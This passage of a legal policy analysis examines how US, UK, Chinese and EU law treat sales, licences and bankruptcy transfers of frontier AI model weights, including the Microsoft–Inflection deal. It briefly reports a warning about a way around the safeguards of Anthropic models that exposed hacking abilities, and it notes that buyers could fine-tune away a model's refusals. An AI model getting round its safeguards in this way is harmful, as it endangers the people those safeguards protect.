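Skadden (2019) notes that CFIUS has always reviewed purchases arising from bankruptcy if they otherwise met its definition of a covered transaction. According to King & Spalding's *CFIUS Bankruptcy Foreclosures and Debt Restructuring*, some investors nevertheless thought bankruptcy was a loophole, so the regulations now expressly include deals that arise from a bankruptcy or a default on debt. In 2013, before that change, CFIUS cleared a Chinese company's purchase of the bankrupt battery maker A123 Systems.

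The regulations still require the deal to be one that CFIUS could have reviewed outside bankruptcy. This matters for a buyer that wants only the weights, because buying assets counts as a controlling purchase only if the assets amount to a US business. Covington's *The New CFIUS* (2019) points out that FIRRMA defines a US business broadly. But the definition still requires someone engaged in commerce, so a hard drive containing the weights does not qualify by itself.

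The regulations illustrate the difference with a maker of armoured vehicles. CFIUS can review a foreign company's purchase of the whole vehicle operation, including the factory, customer lists, technology and staff, but it generally cannot review a foreign company's licence to make vehicles with the technology. A sale of weights with the code, customer contracts and engineers looks like the first case. A sale of the weight files alone falls between the two, and a foreign buyer could try to avoid review by buying only the files. CFIUS might reply that a working model with paying customers is itself a business. That seems right for a lab's main product but less so for an old snapshot the lab never released.

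Foreign lenders raise the same problem. CFIUS generally doesn't review a loan when the lender makes it. According to Law360, CFIUS can gain jurisdiction once default is actual or imminent and the lender has a significant possibility of gaining control of the business. A foreign fund that takes over a defaulting lab would clearly fall under that jurisdiction. A fund that forecloses only on the weights could argue that it has acquired collateral, not a business.

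### Why a licence may fall outside CFIUS

A foreign company that takes a non-exclusive licence to a model does not gain control of a US business, and if it buys no shares, it makes no investment in one. CFIUS therefore probably cannot review the deal, although the licensee may receive the same files as a buyer would.

Congress considered closing this gap. An early version of FIRRMA, introduced in 2017, would have let CFIUS review some deals in which an American technology company supplied a foreign company with intellectual property and technical support. Technology companies objected that CFIUS would then be reviewing ordinary commercial licences, and Congress left such transfers to export controls instead.

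Licence-and-hire deals are hard to classify. A foreign company that licensed a lab's weights and hired most of its researchers might have acquired much of a working business. If it only recruited people one at a time, it would have bought nothing. Lawyers could structure a deal to look more like recruitment, so the classification would depend on how much of the lab's equipment, contracts and management moved with the staff.

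### The export control on weights

American export controls would be the obvious way to cover licences, since they apply to a transfer regardless of its label in the contract. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them through the Export Administration Regulations and a list of controlled items. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added closed model weights to that list as ECCN 4E091.

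The new entry covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, as an article on JD Supra describes, and exporters needed a licence to send them anywhere in the world. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, 100,000 such chips reach the threshold in about 29 days:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the control exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if the closed model passed the threshold. The control would therefore have expired for each closed model once open models caught up, which fits the argument that custody matters mainly while a closed model is ahead.

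Restrictions under the short-lived rule also depended on who owned the recipient. An exception described in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* allowed exports of weights to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in certain allied countries. If a company from elsewhere had bought one of those recipients, the recipient could have lost the exception for later transfers. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule* also included a warning to cloud companies about helping to train a covered model for a customer whose parent company was in certain countries.

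BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials to ignore it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency, found that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, since the government has five years to bring a case.

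The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026. It removed ECCN 4E091 and most of the 2025 rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, by the investment writer Gayed (2026), reports that BIS also deleted the definition of model weights and the provision on weights made abroad with American technology. The repeal was included in a rule on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and the press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes only that subject.

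### What controls weights in December 2026

The control list currently has no entry for model weights. Closed weights probably fall into the general category for unlisted items, which companies can send to most countries without a licence. Companies still need a licence to send them to embargoed countries, to companies on the government's blacklists, or for certain uses, such as weapons of mass destruction or Chinese military intelligence. BIS must decide a licence application, or refer it to the President, within 90 days. Deliberate violations can bring fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

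The repeal probably narrowed CFIUS's reach too. ECCN 4E091 controlled weights for "regional stability", and items controlled for that reason count as critical technologies. Without the entry, weights no longer make a lab a critical technology company on that ground, so fewer foreign investors will have to file. CFIUS can still review a foreign purchase of the whole lab.

The November rule makes it harder for a Chinese-owned company to rent a lot of computing power. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance. An Nvidia H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Holding the 5.6 terabytes of Kimi K3 in memory would take about 70 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. A Chinese-owned buyer of American weights could therefore run several copies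 of a model that size without reaching the threshold.

### The order that withdrew Fable and Mythos

Commerce can also control a model without adding it to the list. Under the export regulations, BIS can notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular item. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent one to Anthropic about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two were the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos.

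The letter, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required a licence for any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models. This applied to every destination and to any foreign person "wherever located", including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that an American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards that gave users access to the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone.

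The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations. According to the letter, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for releasing the models. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had custody of the weights throughout.

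The letter's legal basis was doubtful. The letter relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The main doubt is whether letting someone query a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not. Users see answers but never the weights or code, and BIS has said that a mere chance of obtaining technology is not a release of it. Commerce could reply that users can train a rival model on the answers. The essay responds that engineers can also work out source code from a compiled program, but BIS does not treat showing the compiled program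 to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

### Whether the same power could stop a sale

The government's case would be much stronger for a sale of weights to a foreign buyer, because the buyer receives the files. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS has long counted making software available for download abroad as an export, even when it did not count hosting the same software for foreign users. The Harvard essay also concludes that giving a foreigner the weights is probably a release of technology. So a letter like the one in June could probably stop a lab or its bankruptcy trustee from handing weights to a foreign company.

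Commerce could also act faster than CFIUS. The head of BIS told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the June order and that none needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce could send a letter to a trustee with a foreign bidder the day before closing. Officials would first have to know about the sale, which is likely with a public auction but less likely with a private foreclosure.

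The June letter's reference to "in-country" transfers does not cover a sale between two American companies, because in the export regulations the term means a change of user or use within a foreign country. A company incorporated in the United States generally does not count as a foreign person, whoever owns it. The foreign-backed shell company in the invented auction could therefore incorporate in Delaware and take delivery of the weights in Virginia without this counting as an export. It would need a licence only if a licence requirement applied to that model and it sent the files abroad or showed them to a foreign employee.

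A letter to the seller might not bind the buyer either. BIS addresses these letters to particular companies, so it would probably have to send the new owner a separate one. CFIUS could review the purchase if foreign backers controlled the shell and the assets amounted to a business, but it would have no jurisdiction if the backers were American.

### The British power over assets and licences

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, covers more kinds of transfer. Ministers can review purchases of assets as well as companies, and the Act's definition of an asset includes ideas, information and techniques with economic value, such as trade secrets, source code, algorithms and software. Model weights easily fit this definition, whether or not copyright protects them. The power also covers weights stored abroad if somebody uses them in connection with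 activities in the United Kingdom or to supply customers there.

A buyer has to notify the government before acquiring more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors. One is artificial intelligence, but the requirement covers only certain uses, including cyber security. If the buyer completes such a purchase without approval, the purchase is void. Notifying the government about an asset purchase is voluntary, but ministers can call one in for assessment up to five years after it happens, or up to six months after they learn about it if that is sooner. The first review takes up to 30 working days and a full assessment up to 75 more. Ministers can then impose conditions, block the deal or reverse it.

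The first deal the government blocked under the Act was a licence. The University of Manchester planned to let Beijing Infinite Vision Technology develop, make and sell products based on the university's designs for a vision sensor, a chip that processes images as it captures them. In July 2022 the business secretary prohibited the licence because the technology had possible military uses. The university was not selling a company or giving up ownership of its designs, so the order shows that Britain can block a bare licence of the kind that CFIUS probably cannot review. A licence of model weights would be closely analogous.

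It's less clear that the Act covers hiring, because recruiting a research team gives the employer neither shares nor an asset in the usual sense. If the team's former company also licenses its weights to the employer, ministers can review the licence.

When a company becomes insolvent, the Act treats the official who manages it differently from the eventual buyer. The Act already disregarded an administrator's temporary control, but appointing a liquidator could require government approval if the company was in a sensitive sector. In July 2025 the government announced plans to exempt liquidators, special administrators and official receivers. This makes sense because a delay in approval could leave a failed lab with nobody in charge of its servers. The exemption would not cover whoever buys the company or its weights from the liquidator.

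The Act also applies to British buyers. In July 2022 ministers put conditions on the London private equity firm Epiris's purchase of Sepura, which makes radios for the emergency services. Ministers could therefore review a British shell company's purchase of a lab's weights if they heard about the sale and saw a risk to national security.

### China's reversal of the Manus deal

The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect developed Manus, an AI agent that does tasks such as market research and coding. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the company raised $75 million in a 2025 round led by the American investor Benchmark, then closed its offices in China and moved to Singapore. Meta bought the company in December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

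Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon after the announcement. Meta said that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026), but China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered it to undo the purchase. Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June. On 11 August, Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some user data from its months under Meta.

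China's rules for reviewing foreign investment, in force since 2021, require investors to file before taking control of Chinese companies in certain sensitive fields, including important information technology. The reviewing agency has 15 working days to decide whether to review a deal, 30 for a general review, and a further 60 or more if it finds a possible risk. It can prohibit a deal or make the investor sell what it bought, even if nobody filed the deal. China also has separate controls on technology exports, which can apply to licences.

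The order came even though Manus had already left China and was a Singaporean company by the time of its sale to Meta, an American company. Singapore did not object. Its national development minister said in July that a technology company's home government decides whether it may leave, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). That means the country where a team started may be able to block later owners, even if the company has moved its headquarters and staff.

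The case is a weaker precedent for frontier weights. Manus built its agent largely on other companies' models, so China was mainly trying to keep a team and its know-how. The reversal also came months after the deal closed. Meta could return the shares and cut off shared systems, but its engineers would still know what they had seen. If the target had been a lab with its own frontier model, Meta would have had time to copy the weights before the order.

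### The domestic buyer

The table compares how far the four regimes extend.

| Regime | Non-exclusive licence | Hiring the staff | Bankruptcy sale | Domestic buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS | Probably not | Only if much of the business moves too | Yes, if a foreign buyer gains control of a business; uncertain for weights alone | No |
| US export controls | Yes, if a licence requirement applies and a foreign person gets the files | Only if foreign staff receive controlled technology | Same as for a licence | No |
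| UK Act | Yes | Probably not, without a licence or other asset | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese investment review | Probably not, but export rules may apply | Uncertain | Yes, for foreign buyers in sensitive fields | No |

Both American regimes apply only when the buyer or the destination is foreign. Checking nationality is reasonable if the main worry is a rival state's army or intelligence service, but it is little help in judging whether a buyer can keep hackers out or will leave the safety filters on. A well-run Canadian company might wait months for CFIUS to review its purchase of a lab, while an American investor with no security staff could buy the same lab without review by CFIUS or BIS.

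An American buyer could expose a model's weights through carelessness. Suppose an American fund buys a failed lab's best model for $50 million, rents servers for it and hires two contractors to run them. If the contractors leave the servers open to the internet, a foreign intelligence service can copy the weights without buying anything or applying for a licence. Competition authorities, if they reviewed the sale, would be concerned with market power. To prevent the leak, American law would have to impose duties on whoever holds or operates the model, whatever their nationality. The recent AI safety statutes are the most likely place to find such duties.

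## Which duties under AI safety laws follow the weights to a new owner

American AI safety laws mostly regulate the company that trained a model. A buyer that has never trained a frontier model takes on almost none of that company's duties when it buys the weights. New York's legislature passed a clause in 2025 that would have made many such buyers responsible, but removed it the next year.

### California's training test

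California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the country and notes that the governor vetoed a stricter version in 2024. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold the repealed export control on weights used. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

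Most of the important duties apply only to large developers. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers how they secure unreleased weights. They must also assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally and send the state summaries of those assessments, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short transparency report when they deploy a new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers.

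The revenue test can release a failing lab from its main duties just before it sells its model. Suppose a lab earns $600 million in 2026 and $200 million in 2027. It is a large developer throughout 2027 but not in 2028. If it goes bankrupt in 2027, it must keep following its framework while it looks for a buyer, because a company in Chapter 11 has to obey state law. If it goes bankrupt in 2028, it no longer needs a framework. A lab that never earned $500 million in a year, and has no affiliates with large revenues, never needed one.

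Even a large developer's framework doesn't have to restrict a sale. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it prevents "unauthorized" transfers of unreleased weights, but a sale approved by the board and a bankruptcy judge is authorized. A lab could promise in its framework to sell only to a secure buyer, and breaking that promise would violate the law. But the maximum penalty is small compared with the extra $200 million that the shell company offered in the hypothetical auction. The lab could also change the framework, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

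The sale itself may count as deployment, which SB 53 defines as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. A lab that sold an unreleased frontier model would then have to publish a transparency report by the time it handed over the files, unless the buyer mainly wanted to develop or evaluate the model. The report might reveal that the model exists and what it is for, but it would not have to name the buyer.

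### Which buyers SB 53 covers

A newly formed company that buys only the weights is not a frontier developer under SB 53, because it has not trained a model. Its lack of revenue from the previous year doesn't affect this, since a fund with billions in revenue would also fall outside the law if neither it nor a company it controls had trained a frontier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* likewise describes the law as covering companies that trained, or began training, a high-compute model.

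The duties continue if the buyer purchases the lab's shares, because the company that trained the model still exists. They may increase, since the new parent's revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold. An established lab that buys only the weights probably has duties too, because it is already a frontier developer and its framework must cover its frontier models, which most naturally includes any it has bought. SB 53 therefore adds some compliance costs for the safer bidder in the hypothetical auction and none for the shell company. Bankruptcy sales are usually asset sales, so the duties can lapse in the type of exit most likely to attract an unknown buyer.

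A buyer that retrains the model might become a frontier developer, depending on how a court counts the computing power. SB 53 adds later fine-tuning to the original training run when it measures a model against the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a buyer that fine-tunes the model even briefly has arguably trained a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer also refers to the computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use, which suggests that the buyer's own training must pass the threshold. The second reading fits the wording better, and it would let a buyer train away a model's refusals without taking on any duties.

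It makes sense to regulate whoever trained the model, because few companies can afford to train one and they are easy to find. A law that applied to everyone who possessed a frontier model would cover anyone who downloaded a large enough open-weight model. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027, but it has been told to keep them focused on developers at the frontier, so it might not consider buyers.

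### The clause New York removed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original version of the RAISE Act, defined a large developer as a person that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. Holding a copy of a model did not by itself make someone a large developer. But if a large developer transferred "full intellectual property rights" in the model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient became the large developer and took on all the responsibilities of that status.

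The clause would have covered a buyer that ran the model only internally, because the bill counted using a model as deploying it. Before using the model, the buyer would have needed a written safety and security protocol and appropriate safeguards. It could not have used the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. If someone stole the weights in circumstances that showed an increased risk of such harm, the buyer would have had 72 hours to report it. Penalties would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

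Under the clause, a seller that kept any rights in the model remained the responsible developer, so the parties could have avoided transferring the duties by leaving the seller a minor licence. The clause also leaves unclear what "full intellectual property rights" means for weights that copyright may not protect.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought it into line with California's law. She signed them on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the 2025 article and replaced it with one that uses California's definition of a frontier developer and omits the clause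 about recipients. The stated reasons for the changes don't concern buyers, so the clause may have disappeared simply because California's text had no equivalent.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the amendment replaced a test based on computing power with one based on revenue. The change matters for a failing lab, which may have spent heavily on training but earned little.

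### Ownership filings in New York and Illinois

The amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, includes one rule about changes of ownership. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years and whenever ownership of the model changes. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it.

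The governor of Illinois signed a similar law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law closely follows the definitions in the other two states and adds compulsory independent audits. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a frontier developer as someone who "trains" a frontier model or initiates its training, and requires a new disclosure statement when ownership changes.

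It is debatable whether a buyer that has trained no models must file. Both texts require large frontier developers to file, but they penalize "any person" who operates a large frontier model without a filing that the section requires. A regulator could argue that the broader wording includes the buyer. The buyer would probably have the better argument, which is that the section never required it to file. If the buyer is right, a sale to a shell company might not produce a filing that names the new owner, because the seller has stopped operating the model and the buyer is not a developer.

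Losing the argument would cost the buyer little. The penalty is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, and a year of daily penalties comes to about 0.04% of the shell company's $900 million bid. A filing also gives regulators information but no power to reject the buyer, unlike the transfer approvals some people have proposed.

### Providers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Providers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report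 serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model usually becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁶, or about 29 days on the cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example. Removing a model's safety training can take a tiny fraction of that, so under the guidelines that change alone would not make a buyer the provider.

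A buyer based outside the EU has the same duties as a European one if it is a provider and places the model on the EU market, and it must also appoint a representative in the EU. It is less clear whether a buyer that offers an unmodified model to Europeans is a provider, since it neither developed the model nor commissioned it. The Act makes a company the provider of a high-risk AI system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, but it has no such rule for general-purpose models. The Commission would probably still treat the buyer as the provider, because otherwise nobody might be responsible for the model after the original developer closed.

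A buyer outside the EU that keeps the model to itself has no duties under these rules. The position is less clear for private use inside the EU. A recital, part of the Act's introductory text, exempts some purely internal uses but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission could rely on that sentence, but it would still have to show that the buyer was a provider.

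### Bills in Congress

No federal statute had filled the gap by early December 2026. In June, two members of Congress published a draft bill that would have pre-empted, for three years, state laws on developing AI models, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's main definitions largely matched those in state laws.

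Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover failing labs better than the state laws do. It counts a developer as large if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A lab that had spent heavily and earned little would qualify. But the bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a model or begun to, so it leaves out buyers that have done neither, as the state laws do.

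The bill's emergency powers also apply only to frontier developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a frontier developer's work on a model, or the model's deployment or internal use, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewals possible. The bill defines deployment to include making a model available for copying, so an order could probably stop a lab from handing over its weights. Once a shell company had the weights, the power would no longer apply, because the shell is not a frontier developer.

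The summary also describes this power as federal officials' only way to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. As summarised, the bill might therefore leave the government with less power over the shell than it has now. It would also pre-empt the main duties in the three state laws but preserve generally applicable ones.

Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft in September that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care could help if it applied to whoever operates a model, though the draft would also override state AI laws.

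### The shell company

Suppose a shell company with American owners buys a frontier model from a bankrupt lab. It runs the model on rented servers in Virginia for its own purposes and never retrains it. The foreign-buyer laws do not apply.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who has the main duties | Shell company's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Whoever trained the model | None |
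| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | Repealed | Whoever trained it, or a buyer of all the rights | All of them, if it operates the model in New York and the seller kept no rights |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Starts 1 January 2027 | Whoever trained it | None, except possibly a filing if it operates in New York |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Whoever trained it | None, except possibly a filing if it operates in Illinois |
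| EU AI Act | In force | The provider | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Whoever trained it | None |

The shell does not have to publish a framework, assess what its staff could do with the model, or tell the state if hackers copy the weights. SB 53 might not have required even the lab to report the theft, because it counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. An engineer who warns the authorities about the shell's poor security also lacks the special protection that SB 53 gives to safety staff at frontier developers. California's general whistleblower law mostly protects people who report suspected violations of law, and the shell may not be breaking any.

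If the shell later sells access to the public, it does not become a frontier developer in any of the three states. Other rules, such as state chatbot laws, may then apply, but they deal with how a company treats the users of its product.

### What general law leaves out

Supporters of the present laws can reply that other laws still apply to the shell. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both state that their duties add to those in other laws. A company that lies to customers about its product violates consumer protection law, and one whose carelessness injures someone may be liable for negligence. Hacking is a crime no matter who owns the model, and prosecutors can charge attempts and conspiracies before an attack succeeds.

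These laws give an established company with assets to lose an incentive to be careful, but they do less when the owner is a shell that uses the model privately. Consumer protection law largely does not apply if the shell has no customers. Prosecutors need evidence of a criminal plan, and leaving a server badly protected is not usually a crime. A negligence claim normally requires an injury, and the victim would have to show that the shell's carelessness caused it even though someone else carried out the attack.

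Limited liability weakens the incentive further. Suppose the model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to an attack that causes $1 billion in damage, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. Better security would cost $2 million a year and halve the risk, saving the public $5 million a year. But if the shell has only $20 million in assets, its own expected loss is at most $200,000 a year, and better security would save it at most $100,000. A shell that cared only about its own liability would not pay for the security, even if a court were certain to hold it responsible for the attack.

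## Licence-and-hire deals since Microsoft and Inflection

Since 2024, several large American technology companies have used licence-and-hire deals, or similar arrangements, to take over much of a smaller AI company without buying it. The foreign-buyer laws did not apply to these companies, and most of the deals closed before any state's AI safety law took effect. Competition authorities examined the deals instead, and the most detailed public account comes from a British investigation of Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

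### What Microsoft and Inflection signed

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. It trained its own language models and offered a free chatbot called Pi, designed as a friendly companion. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues. Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), later gathered documents from both companies. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), its full decision on the case, describes five parts of the deal:

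- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff, and almost the whole team moved. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist.
- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement.
- Microsoft made a separate payment for a waiver, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring.
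- Microsoft enlarged a line of credit that it had already given Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money.
- Microsoft agreed that some of the people it had hired would give Inflection technical support for a transition period.

Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters. Inflection had worked with the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave on a cluster that it called one of the largest in the world.

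The CMA removed all payment amounts and the number of people who moved from its published decision. The usual price figure, about $650 million, comes from press reports, and US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) repeat it in a letter to the US antitrust agencies. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* divides it into $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver, which fits the two payments the CMA describes. However, the CMA's total also includes the line of credit, which the reported figure seems to omit, so the deal may have been worth more.

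The $620 million fee is not a reliable price for the weights. According to American Action Forum, Inflection used the money to pay off its investors, so the fee may reflect what they would accept. Microsoft told the CMA that it did not want a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. The licence and the team were useful to Microsoft mainly in combination, and the published decision gives no separate value for the model files.

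### Who could use the models afterwards

Inflection kept ownership of its models and could license them to anyone. Soon after the deal, it announced that it would offer its latest model, Inflection 2.5, to other companies through an interface and licences, including on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's licence covered all of Inflection's existing intellectual property relevant to developing models and chatbots, but not anything Inflection built later.

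The CMA redacted its list of what the licence included, so the public cannot tell whether Microsoft received a copy of the weights, whether it also received earlier snapshots, or whether it ever has to delete them. The senators describe the payment as buying access to Inflection's models. Microsoft told the CMA, more narrowly, that the licence let its new employees use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. A licence could do that without anyone transferring a file.

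The promise of technical support suggests that Inflection had lost much of its knowledge of its own systems, since its new employees needed help from people who now worked for Microsoft. Inflection still had the models and a public chatbot to run. The engineers who left may also have needed continued access to Inflection's servers. The published decision does not describe any security arrangements for that access.

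Inflection appointed Sean White as chief executive on the day of the announcement and a new management team two months later. In August 2024 it limited free use of Pi to reduce the strain on its chips, and let users export their conversations. In October it released a new generation of models for business customers. In November White told TechCrunch that Inflection had stopped competing to build the most advanced models. By then the company was buying small start-ups.

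Inflection 2.5 was close to the frontier at the time of the deal, and in Inflection's own tests it performed fairly well against OpenAI's models. But Inflection had reported using about 10²⁵ operations to train the previous version, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A company with similar models today would probably have no duties under that law, before or after such a deal.

### How a team can count as a business

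The CMA first had to decide whether the deal was a merger. British merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control. It defines an enterprise as all or part of the activities of a business, so an enterprise doesn't have to be a company. The law does not apply when a buyer acquires only "bare assets", such as equipment and staff that it could have found separately on the open market.

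The distinction comes from a 2015 UK Supreme Court case about SeaFrance, a cross-Channel ferry operator that had gone into liquidation and stopped sailing. Eurotunnel bought its ships, and a cooperative of former SeaFrance employees provided the crews. The court accepted that together they had acquired an enterprise, because the ships and crews let them resume much of the old business. By the same reasoning, a buyer that takes a failed AI company's weights from a liquidator and rehires its researchers might also have acquired an enterprise.

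Microsoft argued that it had bought only bare assets. It said employees had resigned one by one and accepted individual offers, which did not depend on how many colleagues also accepted, while some had stayed at Inflection or gone elsewhere. It added that Inflection had kept its products and could decide what to do with them, that its former staff now worked on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, not on Pi, and that Inflection's combined plan to serve consumers and businesses had not moved to Microsoft.

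The CMA looked at the deal's result rather than the form of its contracts. Microsoft needed the waiver before it could make job offers, so the hiring was part of a planned transaction. Unlike the same number of strangers hired separately, the team already had shared projects, priorities and ways of working, and could start on Microsoft's products immediately. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had acquired at least Inflection's consumer AI work.

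The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also found that Inflection's team and its know-how would have been enough for it to review the deal, even without the licence. It reasoned that AI products go out of date quickly, so intellectual property is unlikely to stay valuable unless capable people keep developing it. Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act, ministers can review a licence of weights but probably not recruitment alone. The CMA's finding partly fills that gap, because it allows the CMA to review recruitment, but only for its effect on competition.

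Jurisdiction also depended on size. Inflection did not have enough British turnover, so the CMA had to show that the two businesses together supplied at least 25% of some service in Britain and that the deal increased the share. It used visits to chatbot websites in February 2024:

| Chatbot | Share of UK visits |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60–70% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0–5% |
| Pi | 0–5% |
| All three | 60–70% |

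The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Without ChatGPT, the combined share would have been at most 10%, and the deal would have failed the test on this measure. An investment fund with no chatbot would have had no existing share to combine with Pi's small one, so the CMA could have lacked jurisdiction even if the fund had hired the same people and taken the same files.

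### Why the CMA cleared the deal

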